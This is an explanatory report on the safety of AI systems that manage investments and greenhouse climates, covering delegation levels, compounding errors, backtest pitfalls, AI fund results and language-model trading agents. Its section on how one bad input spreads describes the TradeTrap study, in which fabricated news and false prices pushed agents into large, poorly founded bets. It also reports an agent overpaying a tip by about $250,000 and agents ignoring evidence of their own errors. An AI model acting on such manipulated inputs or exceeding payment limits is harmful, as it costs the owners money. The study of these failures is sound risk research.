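# Delegating Financial Management and Food Production to AI Systems: Safety and Reliability

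## What is handed over when an AI system manages money or food

Delegating financial management or food production to an AI system means letting software make choices that an investor, a shop manager or a grower used to make, such as which shares to buy, how much lettuce to order or how warm to keep a greenhouse. Software has done small parts of this work for decades. Thermostats switch heaters on, and standing orders buy shares at a set price. Newer systems take over more of the judgement, and far more people can use them. In September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). In Canada the cucumber grower Great Lakes Greenhouses let software from the company Koidra control the climate of whole growing compartments in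 trials between 2022 and 2025. *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025) describes those trials from Koidra's side.

The owner hands over an objective, which is a quantity for the system to maximise, such as profit or yield. The owner also hands over the means to pursue it, such as a brokerage account or the controls of a boiler.

### The loop

All these systems run the same loop. They measure the state of something, predict how it will develop, decide on an action, carry it out and measure again.

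For example, an AI system might manage a $10,000 portfolio that its owner wants to keep 20% in stock A and 80% in stock B. If stock A rises by 25%, the system reads the account and finds $2,500 in A and $8,000 in B, so A is now 23.8% of the total. It estimates what a sale would cost in fees and a worse price, and more ambitious versions also estimate which way each stock is likely to move. To get back to 20%, the system orders a sale of $400 of A and a purchase of $400 of B. Prices can move before the orders go through, so it then reads the account again and starts the next round from the updated balances. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* lists this kind of rebalancing among the requests a customer can make.

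Once a day, the software in the Koidra greenhouse drew up a plan from crop records and the weather forecast. Every five minutes, it collected readings and adjusted the setpoints, the target values (such as temperature) that a control system maintains. An older climate computer on the site then operated the equipment to reach them. For example, if the air has cooled to 19 °C on a cold morning but sun is forecast within the hour, the software may leave the heating setpoint unchanged to save gas. The next few readings show whether that was the right decision.

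A fault can enter at any point. During early testing at Great Lakes, disconnected sensors produced abnormally low leaf temperature readings, and a controller that acted on them could have heated a crop that was already warm. Koidra's engineers added filters that discard implausible values.

A controller's objective needs as much care as its sensors. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) describes a cucumber trial in January 2026 with three greenhouse compartments, one run by human experts, one by a self-learning algorithm and one by a simulation of the greenhouse and crop. The goal in all three was to maximise net profit, defined as the value of the harvest minus the cost of electricity, gas and CO₂. A controller with that objective will let the greenhouse cool whenever it predicts that the gas would cost more than the lost cucumbers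 are worth. The grower may want exactly that, but the controller will not account for any cost left out of the calculation, such as a disease that lingers into the next planting.

### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems follow fixed rules. A person writes down what to do in each case, and the software does it. For example, anyone can read the rule "Buy $100 of this stock whenever it falls 2% in a day" and work out what it will do, including that it would keep buying if the company were going bankrupt. Rules can also capture a lot of skill. Koidra's first greenhouse system encoded the decisions of experienced growers. In a single 2022 eggplant trial, the vendor reported that the system's compartment yielded 21.93 kg per square metre, compared with 17.06 kg where the site's growers controlled the climate.

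Predictive models learn from past data to estimate a number, such as tomorrow's price or next week's sales. A person or a rule then has to turn the estimate into an order, and a good estimate does not guarantee a good result. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) notes that a model can be right about share prices most of the time and still trade badly if its mistakes fall on the largest price moves. For example, a model that earns $10 on each of nine days and loses $200 on the tenth has lost $110 overall, despite being right 90% of the time.

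Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes an action, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought higher scores. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the controller manages a simulated tomato greenhouse and makes a decision every 300 seconds (288 a day). It is rewarded for the economic result and penalised when, for instance, the air temperature leaves the range from 10 to 25 °C. Researchers train in simulation so that thousands of bad attempts don't harm real crops, but a high simulated score is hard to interpret. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) points out that a grower also needs to know how the controller achieved the score, since heating, ventilation and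 CO₂ dosing each go wrong in different ways.

Language-model agents are large language models that work in a loop, using tools to gather information and take actions such as placing an order. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, Ruppert describes AI agents as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". Customers instruct them in ordinary language. Robinhood's agents, for example, accept standing instructions called Loops, such as checking the market every morning or running a strategy overnight to "look for opportunities while you sleep". A customer who gives that last instruction has not defined an opportunity, so what the account buys depends on how the model interprets the word. Ruppert also warns that general-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, and that a badly designed reward can steer an agent towards decisions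 that hurt investors.

Working products combine these approaches. Koidra's later controller used reinforcement learning, but its engineers first trained it to imitate the growers' rules because the harvest comes too late to guide an untrained controller. They also kept fixed constraints on whatever it learned.

### How much the system may do

The delegation level is the amount of freedom that the owner grants.

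| Delegation level | Money | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An agent lists the risks in a portfolio, and the customer does any trading | Software recommends setpoints, and the grower enters them |
| Act after approval | An agent prepares an order and waits for the customer to confirm it | Software drafts tomorrow's climate plan and waits for the grower to accept it |
| Act alone within limits | An agent trades without confirmation, from one account and up to a set size | A controller runs heating and vents but has no access to lighting or irrigation |
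| Act alone without limits | An agent trades without confirmation or a size limit, from an account that holds all its owner's savings | A language model runs a plant's light, heat, fan and water with no human backup |

One product can span several levels. Robinhood's customers can ask for analysis only, require their approval for each trade, or let the agent trade without it. The agent can read all of a customer's accounts but trade only in its own separate account. The Information reported in July 2026 that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research. The separation protects only the money kept outside the agent's account, so an account holding all of someone's savings belongs in the bottom row.

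Greenhouse systems vary as widely in how much control they are given. Koidra's system had a recommendation mode and a manual override, and for parts of the project the site did not let it control lighting or irrigation. A rival product, Blue Radix's Crop Controller, adjusts climate and irrigation without human action and every hour recalculates for the next three days, according to the vendor's claims in HortiDaily's *regaining control through autonomous growing*. The unsupervised plant in the table was a tomato that a developer handed over to Anthropic's model Claude in an experiment described in dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*.

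*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this one back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a better-known descendant. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. For example, a designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or safely let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job.

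*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates who authorises an action from whether anyone can undo it. A payment, unlike a draft, is hard to reverse no matter who approved it, so asking a person to confirm it helps only if they notice a mistake before it goes through. Feng and colleagues worry that people who approve many actions stop checking them. Hard limits, which simple code or hardware enforces and the AI system cannot change, do not depend on anyone's attention.

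### Where money and food differ

An automated order can reach an exchange in milliseconds, and Robinhood warns its customers that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Greenhouse air responds over minutes to hours and the crop over weeks to months, so a grower has far more time to step in. The slower response also delays evidence of whether the system's decisions worked. A trader can study the result of each trade, but Koidra's cucumber trial of 18 July to 18 October 2022 had time for about 26,500 five-minute adjustments and produced only one comparison, 15.9 kg per square metre under the software against 13.7 under the growers. Those two figures don't show which adjustments helped.

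Completed trades are usually final. An owner who regrets a purchase can sell again, but only at the new price, and bears any loss. Software can reverse a change to a temperature setpoint within minutes, but that doesn't undo the effect on the plants. A few cool hours may slow growth slightly, while a night of frost can kill the crop and leave the grower waiting for the next planting.

Finance and food production both rely on buffers, reserves that absorb a mistake before it does lasting damage. A greenhouse stays warm for a while after the heating fails, moist soil carries a plant through missed waterings, and warehouses and other growers can cover a shortfall in the food supply. Most of these buffers run down slowly enough for people to notice. Investors rely on spare cash, varied holdings, and liquidity, which is how much of an asset they can trade quickly without moving its price much.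 Liquidity can disappear within minutes, often when many people want to sell.

Financial losses also differ from crop losses. When an agent sells shares too cheaply, the buyer gains much of what the owner loses, whereas a dead crop is lost to everyone. Robinhood's terms leave the customer with all the risk of an agent's trades, although Roberts found it unclear who would be legally liable. A grower bears the first loss from a failed crop, but shortages from widespread crop failures, like market panics, also affect people who never chose to delegate anything.

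### How small error rates add up

A system that decides every 30 minutes for 100 days, the rhythm and length of the tomato experiment, makes 48 decisions a day and 4,800 in all. Suppose that each decision has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 4,800 × 0.001 = 4.8. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of a run with no error at all is

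0.999^4,800 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same formula round. With a chance *p* of getting each step right, the chance of a clean record falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *p* = 0.999 and *s* = 0.5 that is 693 decisions, so a first error is more likely than not by the fifteenth day. The formula has an encouraging side, since halving the error rate doubles the length of run that a system can manage at the same odds.

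A system can sometimes correct an error before it causes a loss. If the pump gives a plant too much water, the next reading shows wet soil and the system can hold back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple probability model to show how much such recovery matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 25% chance of correction at each step, about six in ten survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a designer may gain as much from catching mistakes as from preventing them.

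The weakest assumption in the calculation is that errors are independent. The same average of 4.8 errors could come from a 10% chance of a day on which all 48 decisions are wrong. Nine runs in ten would then have no errors, and the tenth could kill the plant. Errors cluster in this way when they share a cause. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI* reports that every device stayed off for 14 hours after the tomato's microcontroller crashed. That single fault affected 28 half-hourly decisions. The plant wilted but recovered.

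A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals, and larger models did no better. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so the problem probably matters less for the strongest agents now in use.

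Agents can also fail by ignoring evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, using a language model to read and mark each record. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often runs fail. Its findings fit the view in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

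### When the world changes

The 0.1% in the calculation usually comes from tests on past data, and it holds only while conditions resemble those in the data. Distribution shift is a change in conditions that makes a system's training data a poor guide to the cases it now handles. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses financial markets as its example, because they switch between recognisably different states, or regimes. A model tuned to one regime will often fail in another. A backtest tries a trading strategy on past prices, so a good result gives no protection if those prices all come from a regime that has ended.

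*FineFT* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for futures trading, records such a break in the Bitcoin market in autumn 2022 and attributes it to news about US inflation that drew in new buyers. The trading system had no access to the news, only to indicators computed from market data. Those indicators moved outside the range in its earlier data, and from then on it based every decision on experience from different market conditions.

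Growing conditions in greenhouses also change over time. In Koidra's last trial, the software's cucumbers were planted about three weeks later in the autumn than the growers' crop next door, and they received a third less light over their life.

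## How software picks stocks and manages portfolios

Most robo-advisers put a customer's savings into a suitable mix of funds and keep the account close to that mix. They do not try to predict markets, so changing markets do them less harm. Other software buys the shares with the highest predicted returns.

### Robo-advisers

The economist William Sharpe founded Financial Engines, the forerunner of these services, in 1996. According to Morningstar's *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023), it first gave online advice that customers had to carry out themselves, and only later managed their money directly.

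A new customer fills in a questionnaire about their goals, when they will need the money and how they feel about losses. The software turns the answers into a risk level. Schwab's service has 12 levels, according to Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025). Each level has a target mix, such as 60% in share funds and 40% in bond funds. Most providers use index funds, which hold a whole market at low cost instead of trying to pick the best performers.

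The software then rebalances the portfolio. When share prices fall, it sells some bonds and buys shares to get back to 60%, whereas a frightened investor might sell shares. That discipline is one of the main arguments for automation, although it helps only if the market recovers.

The questionnaire is a weak point. Morningstar (2025) assessed 16 US providers and criticised E-Trade's short questionnaire for leaving out a customer's total wealth and how long they plan to invest. Someone who is buying a house next year can't wait for the market to recover, even if they are as comfortable with losses as a long-term investor. Without that information, the software can choose a portfolio that is too risky for them, and accurate rebalancing won't correct the mistake.

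Low fees are the clearest benefit. The median robo-adviser in the Morningstar assessment charged 0.25% of assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser. If $10,000 grows by 6% a year before those fees, the customer has about $53,500 after 30 years at the lower fee and $43,200 at the higher one. PLANADVISER (2025) reports that Vanguard's service costs 0.20% a year, including fund fees, and accepts accounts from $100. Index funds also spread even a small account over many companies, so one company's bankruptcy does little damage.

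Some services are much worse value than they appear from their headline price. Acorns' cheapest plan costs $3 a month, which Morningstar calculated as 2.53% a year on Acorns' estimated average account of $1,425. Ally charges no advisory fee for a portfolio that holds 30% in cash, and 0.30% a year for one that holds 2%. If the invested money earns three percentage points a year more than the cash, the customer loses 0.84% of the portfolio a year by holding the extra cash, nearly three times the fee saved.

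Robo-advisers have not displaced human advisers, although some forecasters expected them to. Morningstar estimated US robo-adviser assets at $634–754 billion in 2024, in a retail market of $36.8 trillion. J.P. Morgan closed its robo-adviser in late 2023, and all but one of the remaining providers now offer some contact with a person.

### How a machine-learning stock picker works

*Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a stock picker's work into five stages: finding useful data, turning it into a trading signal, building a portfolio, placing the orders and controlling risk.

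The inputs, called features, are numbers that describe each company, such as its size, its recent returns and its profits relative to its share price. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026) built a neural network that used public information. Its inputs came from more than 900 numerical signals per stock and the text of over 2 million company filings, 697 million news articles and 261,179 earnings calls. Training adjusts such a network to predict stock returns from the features known on an earlier date. The researchers choose among versions of the model using data from a later period, and then make predictions for a period not used in training or selection.

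The next step turns predicted returns into amounts of money. The standard method, mean-variance optimisation, chooses the portfolio that maximises

wᵀμ − (λ/2) wᵀΣw.

Here *w* is the share of the portfolio in each stock, and *μ* is each stock's predicted return above the interest on cash. *Σ* describes how much each stock's return varies and how closely the stocks move together. *λ* sets how heavily the investor penalises risk. The first term is the portfolio's expected return, and the second is a penalty that grows when the holdings are volatile or tend to fall together.

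The formula can turn small forecasting errors into large trades. Take two stocks that each have a volatility of 20% a year and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always move together. With *λ* = 2 and a predicted return of 5% for both, the best portfolio has 33% in each and the rest in cash. If the forecast for the first stock rises to 6%, the best portfolio has 99% in the first stock and a bet against the second worth 26% of the portfolio. One percentage point is well within the error of any stock forecast, so designers usually cap the size of each position and add a charge for trading to the objective.

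The last step is to execute the trades. A large order can push the price up before the fund has finished buying, so the software splits it into small orders and spreads them over hours or days. If it trades too slowly, the predicted price rise may happen before the fund owns the shares.

### Why a small edge can be worth having

No model forecasts individual stocks well, but a weak forecast can still be useful if the fund applies it many times. Investors summarise this in a rule called the fundamental law of active management:

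risk-adjusted return ≈ forecasting skill × √(number of independent bets).

Skill here means the correlation between forecasts and results, and risk-adjusted return means the average gain over a benchmark divided by the volatility of that gain. A forecaster who is right on 52.5% of even-money bets has a skill of 0.05. With 100 independent bets a year, the risk-adjusted return is about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. With 400 bets it is 1.0, which most fund managers would consider very good.

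Software suits this work under the rule because a program can compare thousands of companies every day, while an analyst can follow perhaps a few dozen. But bets are easy to overcount. A fund that buys shares in 50 banks because it expects interest rates to rise has made closer to one bet than 50. The rule also leaves out trading costs, which grow with the number of bets.

### Why backtests look better than real trading

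The usual measure of success in a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return. A strategy that earns 8% a year above cash with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Luck makes this number very noisy. Even for a single strategy with a true ratio of 0.5, *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that an investor needs 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that the result is not noise. Few datasets are that long, and markets change a lot in that time.

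Trying many strategies makes the problem much worse. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies that are all worthless, each on five years of data. The true Sharpe ratio of each is zero, but the measured annual ratio varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√5 = 0.447. If the strategies are independent and their returns roughly follow a bell curve, the best of the 1,000 will on average land 3.24 standard errors above zero:

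3.24 × 0.447 ≈ 1.45.

The researcher now has a worthless strategy that looks excellent. A single worthless strategy would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 only about once in 1,700 tries, so the winner will impress anyone who doesn't see the other 999. Computers make this kind of search very easy. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, note that analysts can test millions of strategies and that researchers and investors tend to report only the successes.

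Their correction is to compare a result with the best that luck would produce. First, estimate the Sharpe ratio SR₀ expected from the best of *N* worthless strategies:

SR₀ ≈ s × [0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))],

where *s* is the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, *e* is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. (For the 1,000 strategies this approximation gives 1.46.) Then work out how far the measured ratio SR lies above that bar:

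deflated Sharpe = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

*T* is the number of returns in the test, and both ratios are per period, such as per day. The terms γ₃ and γ₄ describe the shape of the returns. They lower the score of a strategy that makes small, steady gains but occasionally has a huge loss, because a short test may miss those losses. The score is a confidence level between 0 and 1. The lucky winner with a ratio of 1.45 scores about 0.5 and would need a ratio of about 2.2 to score 0.95.

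*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how severe the correction can be. It logs every trial, and the count had reached 545 when the main strategies were evaluated on 139 days of data. For one strategy, the bar was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or roughly 4.1 a year, and none of the paper's portfolios came near it. Most published results come with no such log, so an outsider has to guess *N*, the number of trials. The formula also treats the trials as independent. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that the selection inflates this figure. It also notes that the formula sets the bar somewhat too high because many of the candidates are similar.

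Errors in the data can inflate a backtest even when only one strategy is tested. One such error is survivorship bias, which occurs when a test leaves out companies that failed or shrank. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measured this bias for an index of smaller Indian companies. A test on the survivors alone showed a return of 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for the complete list.

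Backtests can also mislead when the model is given data from the future. A much-cited study found that machine learning could pick winning mutual funds, but a coding error gave the model February's returns when it was choosing funds for February. IFA, an adviser that sells index portfolios and so has an interest in the answer, says the result disappeared after the error was corrected. Firstlinks adds that the corrected model could still help identify funds likely to do badly. Even without such mistakes, different backtesting programs can give materially different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

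Trading costs can remove a real edge. Replacing a whole portfolio every month means selling it and buying a new one 12 times a year. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, trading costs 12 × 2 × 0.1% = 2.4% a year, so a 3% edge in the backtest shrinks to 0.6%. Hu and colleagues note that machine-learning signals tend to be short-lived and to select stocks that are expensive to trade.

An edge can also fade after publication. Once other investors know that a certain kind of share tends to rise, they buy it sooner and push up the price, so later buyers gain less. A backtest that covers the years before publication counts profits that are no longer available. An edge can also fade through distribution shift, when markets stop resembling the data a strategy was built on, even if nobody copies the strategy. The CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) cites research in which portfolios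 built with language models did well in stable markets and worse in volatile ones.

### How many funds use it

Few funds let an AI system choose their investments. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), from the EU securities regulator ESMA, searched the documents of 44,000 funds and found 145 that described using AI or machine learning to invest. The 106 still on the market in early 2024 held just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the money in the main class of EU retail funds. AI was the main driver of decisions in about 30% of the 145. The search will have missed funds that use AI for research but don't mention it in their documents.

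ESMA's later survey, *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), had similar findings. It covers 836 uses of AI that firms reported in the third quarter of 2025. Only 19 were for portfolio optimisation, 10 for algorithmic trading and two for robo-advice. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. Many respondents were small, and nearly half were in Portugal or Malta, so the survey may not reflect the largest trading firms.

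AI is much more common as an assistant. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or planned to within a year, mainly to analyse data and process information. The French regulator AMF (2026) likewise reports that fund managers mostly use AI for data analysis, compliance and help with decisions. Most of these systems are at the advising level of delegation.

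### The record of AI-run funds

The most impressive results come from simulations. Researchers at Stanford and Boston College built an "AI analyst" that used public information to adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 US mutual funds every three months. From 1990 to 2020, the adjusted portfolios beat 93% of the human managers, Fortune (2025) reports. But this was a test on past data, and no investor in 1990 had the computing power or methods to trade this way. If many funds had done so, prices would have adjusted and much of the advantage would probably have disappeared.

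Funds open to the public have done far worse. Wyatt and Smith (2024), in *AI-powered stock ETFs were hyped as superior investments. Then reality hit*, looked at exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose shares trade on an exchange) that advertised themselves as fully run by AI. Their main table includes five funds that had closed among its eight, so the results are not inflated by survivorship bias (counting only funds that lasted). All eight trailed the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Their average return was 0.5% a year, compared with 9.7% for the index over the same periods.

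That average overstates the gap somewhat. It covers only eight funds, several of which lasted less than two years, and some bought foreign shares or followed a narrow theme such as the metaverse, for which the S&P 500 is a poor comparison. The longest-running fund, AIEQ, is a fairer test. It returned 7.84% a year from its launch in 2017 to August 2024, while the index returned 14.07%. The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark* cites a Wall Street Journal count in which almost all of at least 13 AI-managed ETFs trailed the market in 2025. They trailed mainly because they held too little in AI companies, whose shares were rising fast.

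Human managers usually lose to index funds too. Only 21% of actively managed US funds survived and beat comparable index funds over the ten years to 2025, according to Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026). Studies that compare AI funds with human-run ones find a smaller difference, or none. ESMA compared 35 equity funds that declared using AI with 7,739 that did not, over the three years to mid-2024. After adjustment for risk and costs, the AI funds trailed their benchmarks by 0.37% a quarter and the others by 0.35%. With only 35 AI funds, the study could easily have missed an advantage of half a percentage point a year. It also required at least eight quarters of data, which excluded funds that closed quickly.

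An earlier US study by Chen and Ren was more favourable, finding that AI-powered mutual funds roughly matched the market and beat their human-managed peers. The Evidence-Based Investor attributes most of the lead to lower trading costs, since the AI funds replaced 31% of their holdings a year, compared with 72% for the human-managed funds. The AI funds were also less prone to common human errors, such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers. This supports the case for discipline, though the comparison covered only 26 months.

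The best evidence that machine learning has produced real profits comes from hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) studied 7,896 US hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. Before 2017, funds that used AI to generate trading signals beat the rest by about 0.5 percentage points a month, a very large margin. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for the early adopters. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) notes that the AI funds also beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 points a month, which suggests that the profits came from the strategies and not just from better-run firms. The fading lead is consistent with competitors finding the same opportunities.

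Two other studies suggest that AI may do more good when people keep control of the portfolio. Hu and colleagues compared the holdings of US mutual funds with their neural network's signals between 2002 and 2022. The tenth of funds that followed the signals most closely beat the tenth that followed them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. The successful funds traded relatively little, so their managers were probably selective about which signals to use. However, Hu and colleagues inferred the use of machine learning from what a fund held, so a manager who made the same choices by reading company accounts would score just as well. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 earned 3% to 5% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of investment company had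 no significant gain.

Ordinary savers can't buy most hedge funds, so they have to choose among public products. Pensions & Investments' *AIEQ* (2026) shows that AIEQ, a stock-picking fund, charged 0.75% a year in July 2026. Vanguard's robo-adviser charged 0.20% in 2025 for a whole portfolio of index funds. AIEQ therefore has to earn 0.55 percentage points more each year before fees to match the robo-adviser's return after fees.

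## Language-model agents that place trades

A stock-picking model produces numbers, and other software turns them into orders. A language-model agent can read the news, choose a share, decide how much to buy and send the order itself. In public tests so far, most of these agents have failed to beat an investor who bought and held the same assets.

### One trade, step by step

Many trading agents are teams in which language models play several roles, each with its own instructions. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one called TradeAgent. Its analysts study a company's accounts, the news, the mood on social media and the price chart. Researchers debate the findings, and a trader turns the debate into a proposal. A risk manager and a portfolio manager check the proposal before the order goes out.

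Suppose the news analyst reads that a company has raised its sales forecast. The article could be false or out of date. When Qian and colleagues had people check a sample of the daily news summaries their agents received, seven had date problems, mostly because a current link led to an article that was a day or two old. If other investors have already pushed the share price from $47 to $50 on the news, the agent will pay $3 more per share than it would have before the rise.

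The researchers then argue for and against buying. A debate can expose weak reasoning, but not a false claim that both sides took from the same article.

Suppose a trading agent proposes putting 5% of a $20,000 account into a share priced at $50. That is $1,000, or 20 shares. If the model misplaces a decimal point, the order becomes 200 shares and uses half the account. Ordinary code does this calculation reliably, and Hua and colleagues point out that agents do not need to replace conventional software for sizing positions, placing orders or enforcing risk rules.

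The risk manager compares the proposed trade with the account's limits, which works only if it has an accurate record of the account's holdings. If the broker fills an order for 20 shares but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may send the order again. A risk manager that relies on the agent's records will find no shares and approve the second order, leaving the account with 40. To catch the mistake, the risk manager has to get the account's holdings from the broker.

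Payments can go wrong in the same way. In one reported case, an agent that was supposed to send a small tip sent about $250,000. A fixed cap on each payment would stop a mistake like that, whatever caused it.

The order itself can also be wrong. The agent might confuse two similar ticker symbols, sell instead of buy, or accept any price when it should have set a maximum. The agent might also act too slowly. Each round of debate requires more calls to the model, so Hua and colleagues consider debate better suited to major portfolio decisions than to rapid trading.

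Research on these agents has concentrated on finding trades. This is a core function of all 20 systems that Hua and colleagues compared, while risk management is a core function of only nine and order execution of only three. Of the 17 systems that use several agents, two have an explicit gate that blocks actions that break a rule.

### How one bad input spreads

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed one part of a trading agent at a time and observed the effect on the rest. They gave two agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of stock prices for about 100 large US companies, with no trading fees. One agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

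Without extra news, the free-form agent's largest position was 39% of its portfolio. When the researchers added real news, the largest position rose to 80%, the return rose from 7.8% to 11.6%, and volatility more than doubled. When they replaced some of the news with invented crises and breakthroughs but left prices unchanged, the return fell to 5.3% and the largest position was still 77%. A month is too short to conclude much from the returns. The change in position size is more informative, and most of it came from real news. With the false stories added, the agent kept making large bets but had worse reasons for them.

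Under the same fake news, the fixed-sequence agent never put more than 19% of its portfolio into one share. It also kept almost three-quarters of its money in cash on average, and the fake-news comparison doesn't include a run of that agent without fake news, so it is hard to judge how much harm the stories did. Yan and colleagues attribute the agent's stability to its structure, because its decisions still relied on the false stories. This is a good argument for capping position size, which limits the damage even when nobody has noticed that the information is wrong.

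In another experiment, the researchers fed an agent false prices that showed a crash followed by a rebound. The agent bought heavily during the fake crash and sold everything a day later. Both decisions were reasonable given those prices, so a reviewer who saw only the agent's reasoning might have approved them.

### What customers can buy

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its brokerage on 27 May 2026. Robinhood (2026) described the service at launch as a beta that traded only shares, but options trading soon followed. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and some were using them to compare an agent's results with their own or to have several agents compete.

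Robinhood (2026) reported that the total had passed 150,000 accounts by late September and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, though a use can be as small as looking up a price. For comparison, the company's conventional automated investing service had more than 285,000 customers in April.

The agents that Robinhood unveiled on 29 September work inside its app, so customers no longer have to connect anything. Robinhood said the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers and that standing instructions, called Loops, would follow. Customers can choose from models including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to 卜's Chinese news report on the launch, *睡着觉也能炒股？*.

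By default, the app asks customers to approve each trade, and they can also cap the size of a single trade. With the earlier service, customers get a notification whenever the agent trades and can disconnect it with one tap. Disconnecting stops new orders, but the customer still owns whatever the agent has bought. Robinhood does not supervise or audit agents that customers bring themselves.

Running costs can take a large share of a small account. Robinhood sells agents access to outside data, mostly for $5 to $10 a month and in one case for $30. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, so an agent trading a $1,000 account would have to earn 12% a year just to cover it. Most models also cost money to use, although GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of 2026.

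Robinhood's income depends on how much customers trade. It charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for sending them customers' orders. An agent that trades often can therefore earn money for Robinhood while losing money for the customer using it. The Information notes that the payments could shrink if agents trade on news faster than people do, because their orders would then be less profitable for the trading firms.

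### What professional firms allow

Professional traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders often negotiate large deals directly with people they know, and an agent has no such contacts. They have an obvious interest in concluding that agents won't replace them soon, but other evidence is consistent with that view. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in late November on a survey in which nearly half of firms regularly used generative AI but gave it little autonomy.

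Firms mostly use agents to support people. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes agents that analyse investments, risks and possible portfolios for human managers. The investment firm Acadian goes further and uses AI to carry out trades under human oversight, according to its deputy chief investment officer in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026). Adoption figures may be too high. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends scepticism about banks' claims because firms have no clear definition of an agent and no good way to measure what one earns.

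A Robinhood customer can therefore give an agent more freedom than many professional firms do. The sums are usually much smaller, but a customer has no risk department to notice when something goes wrong.

### When the model remembers the answer

A backtest is the quickest way to find out whether an agent makes money, but it can unintentionally overstate a language model's skill if the model's training data extends past the dates being tested. For example, a recent model tested on whether to buy Nvidia shares in January 2023 was probably trained on many articles about the huge rise that followed, so it can recommend the purchase without any ability to forecast. This problem is called memory leakage, and instructing the model to ignore events after the test date does not remove what it learned about them.

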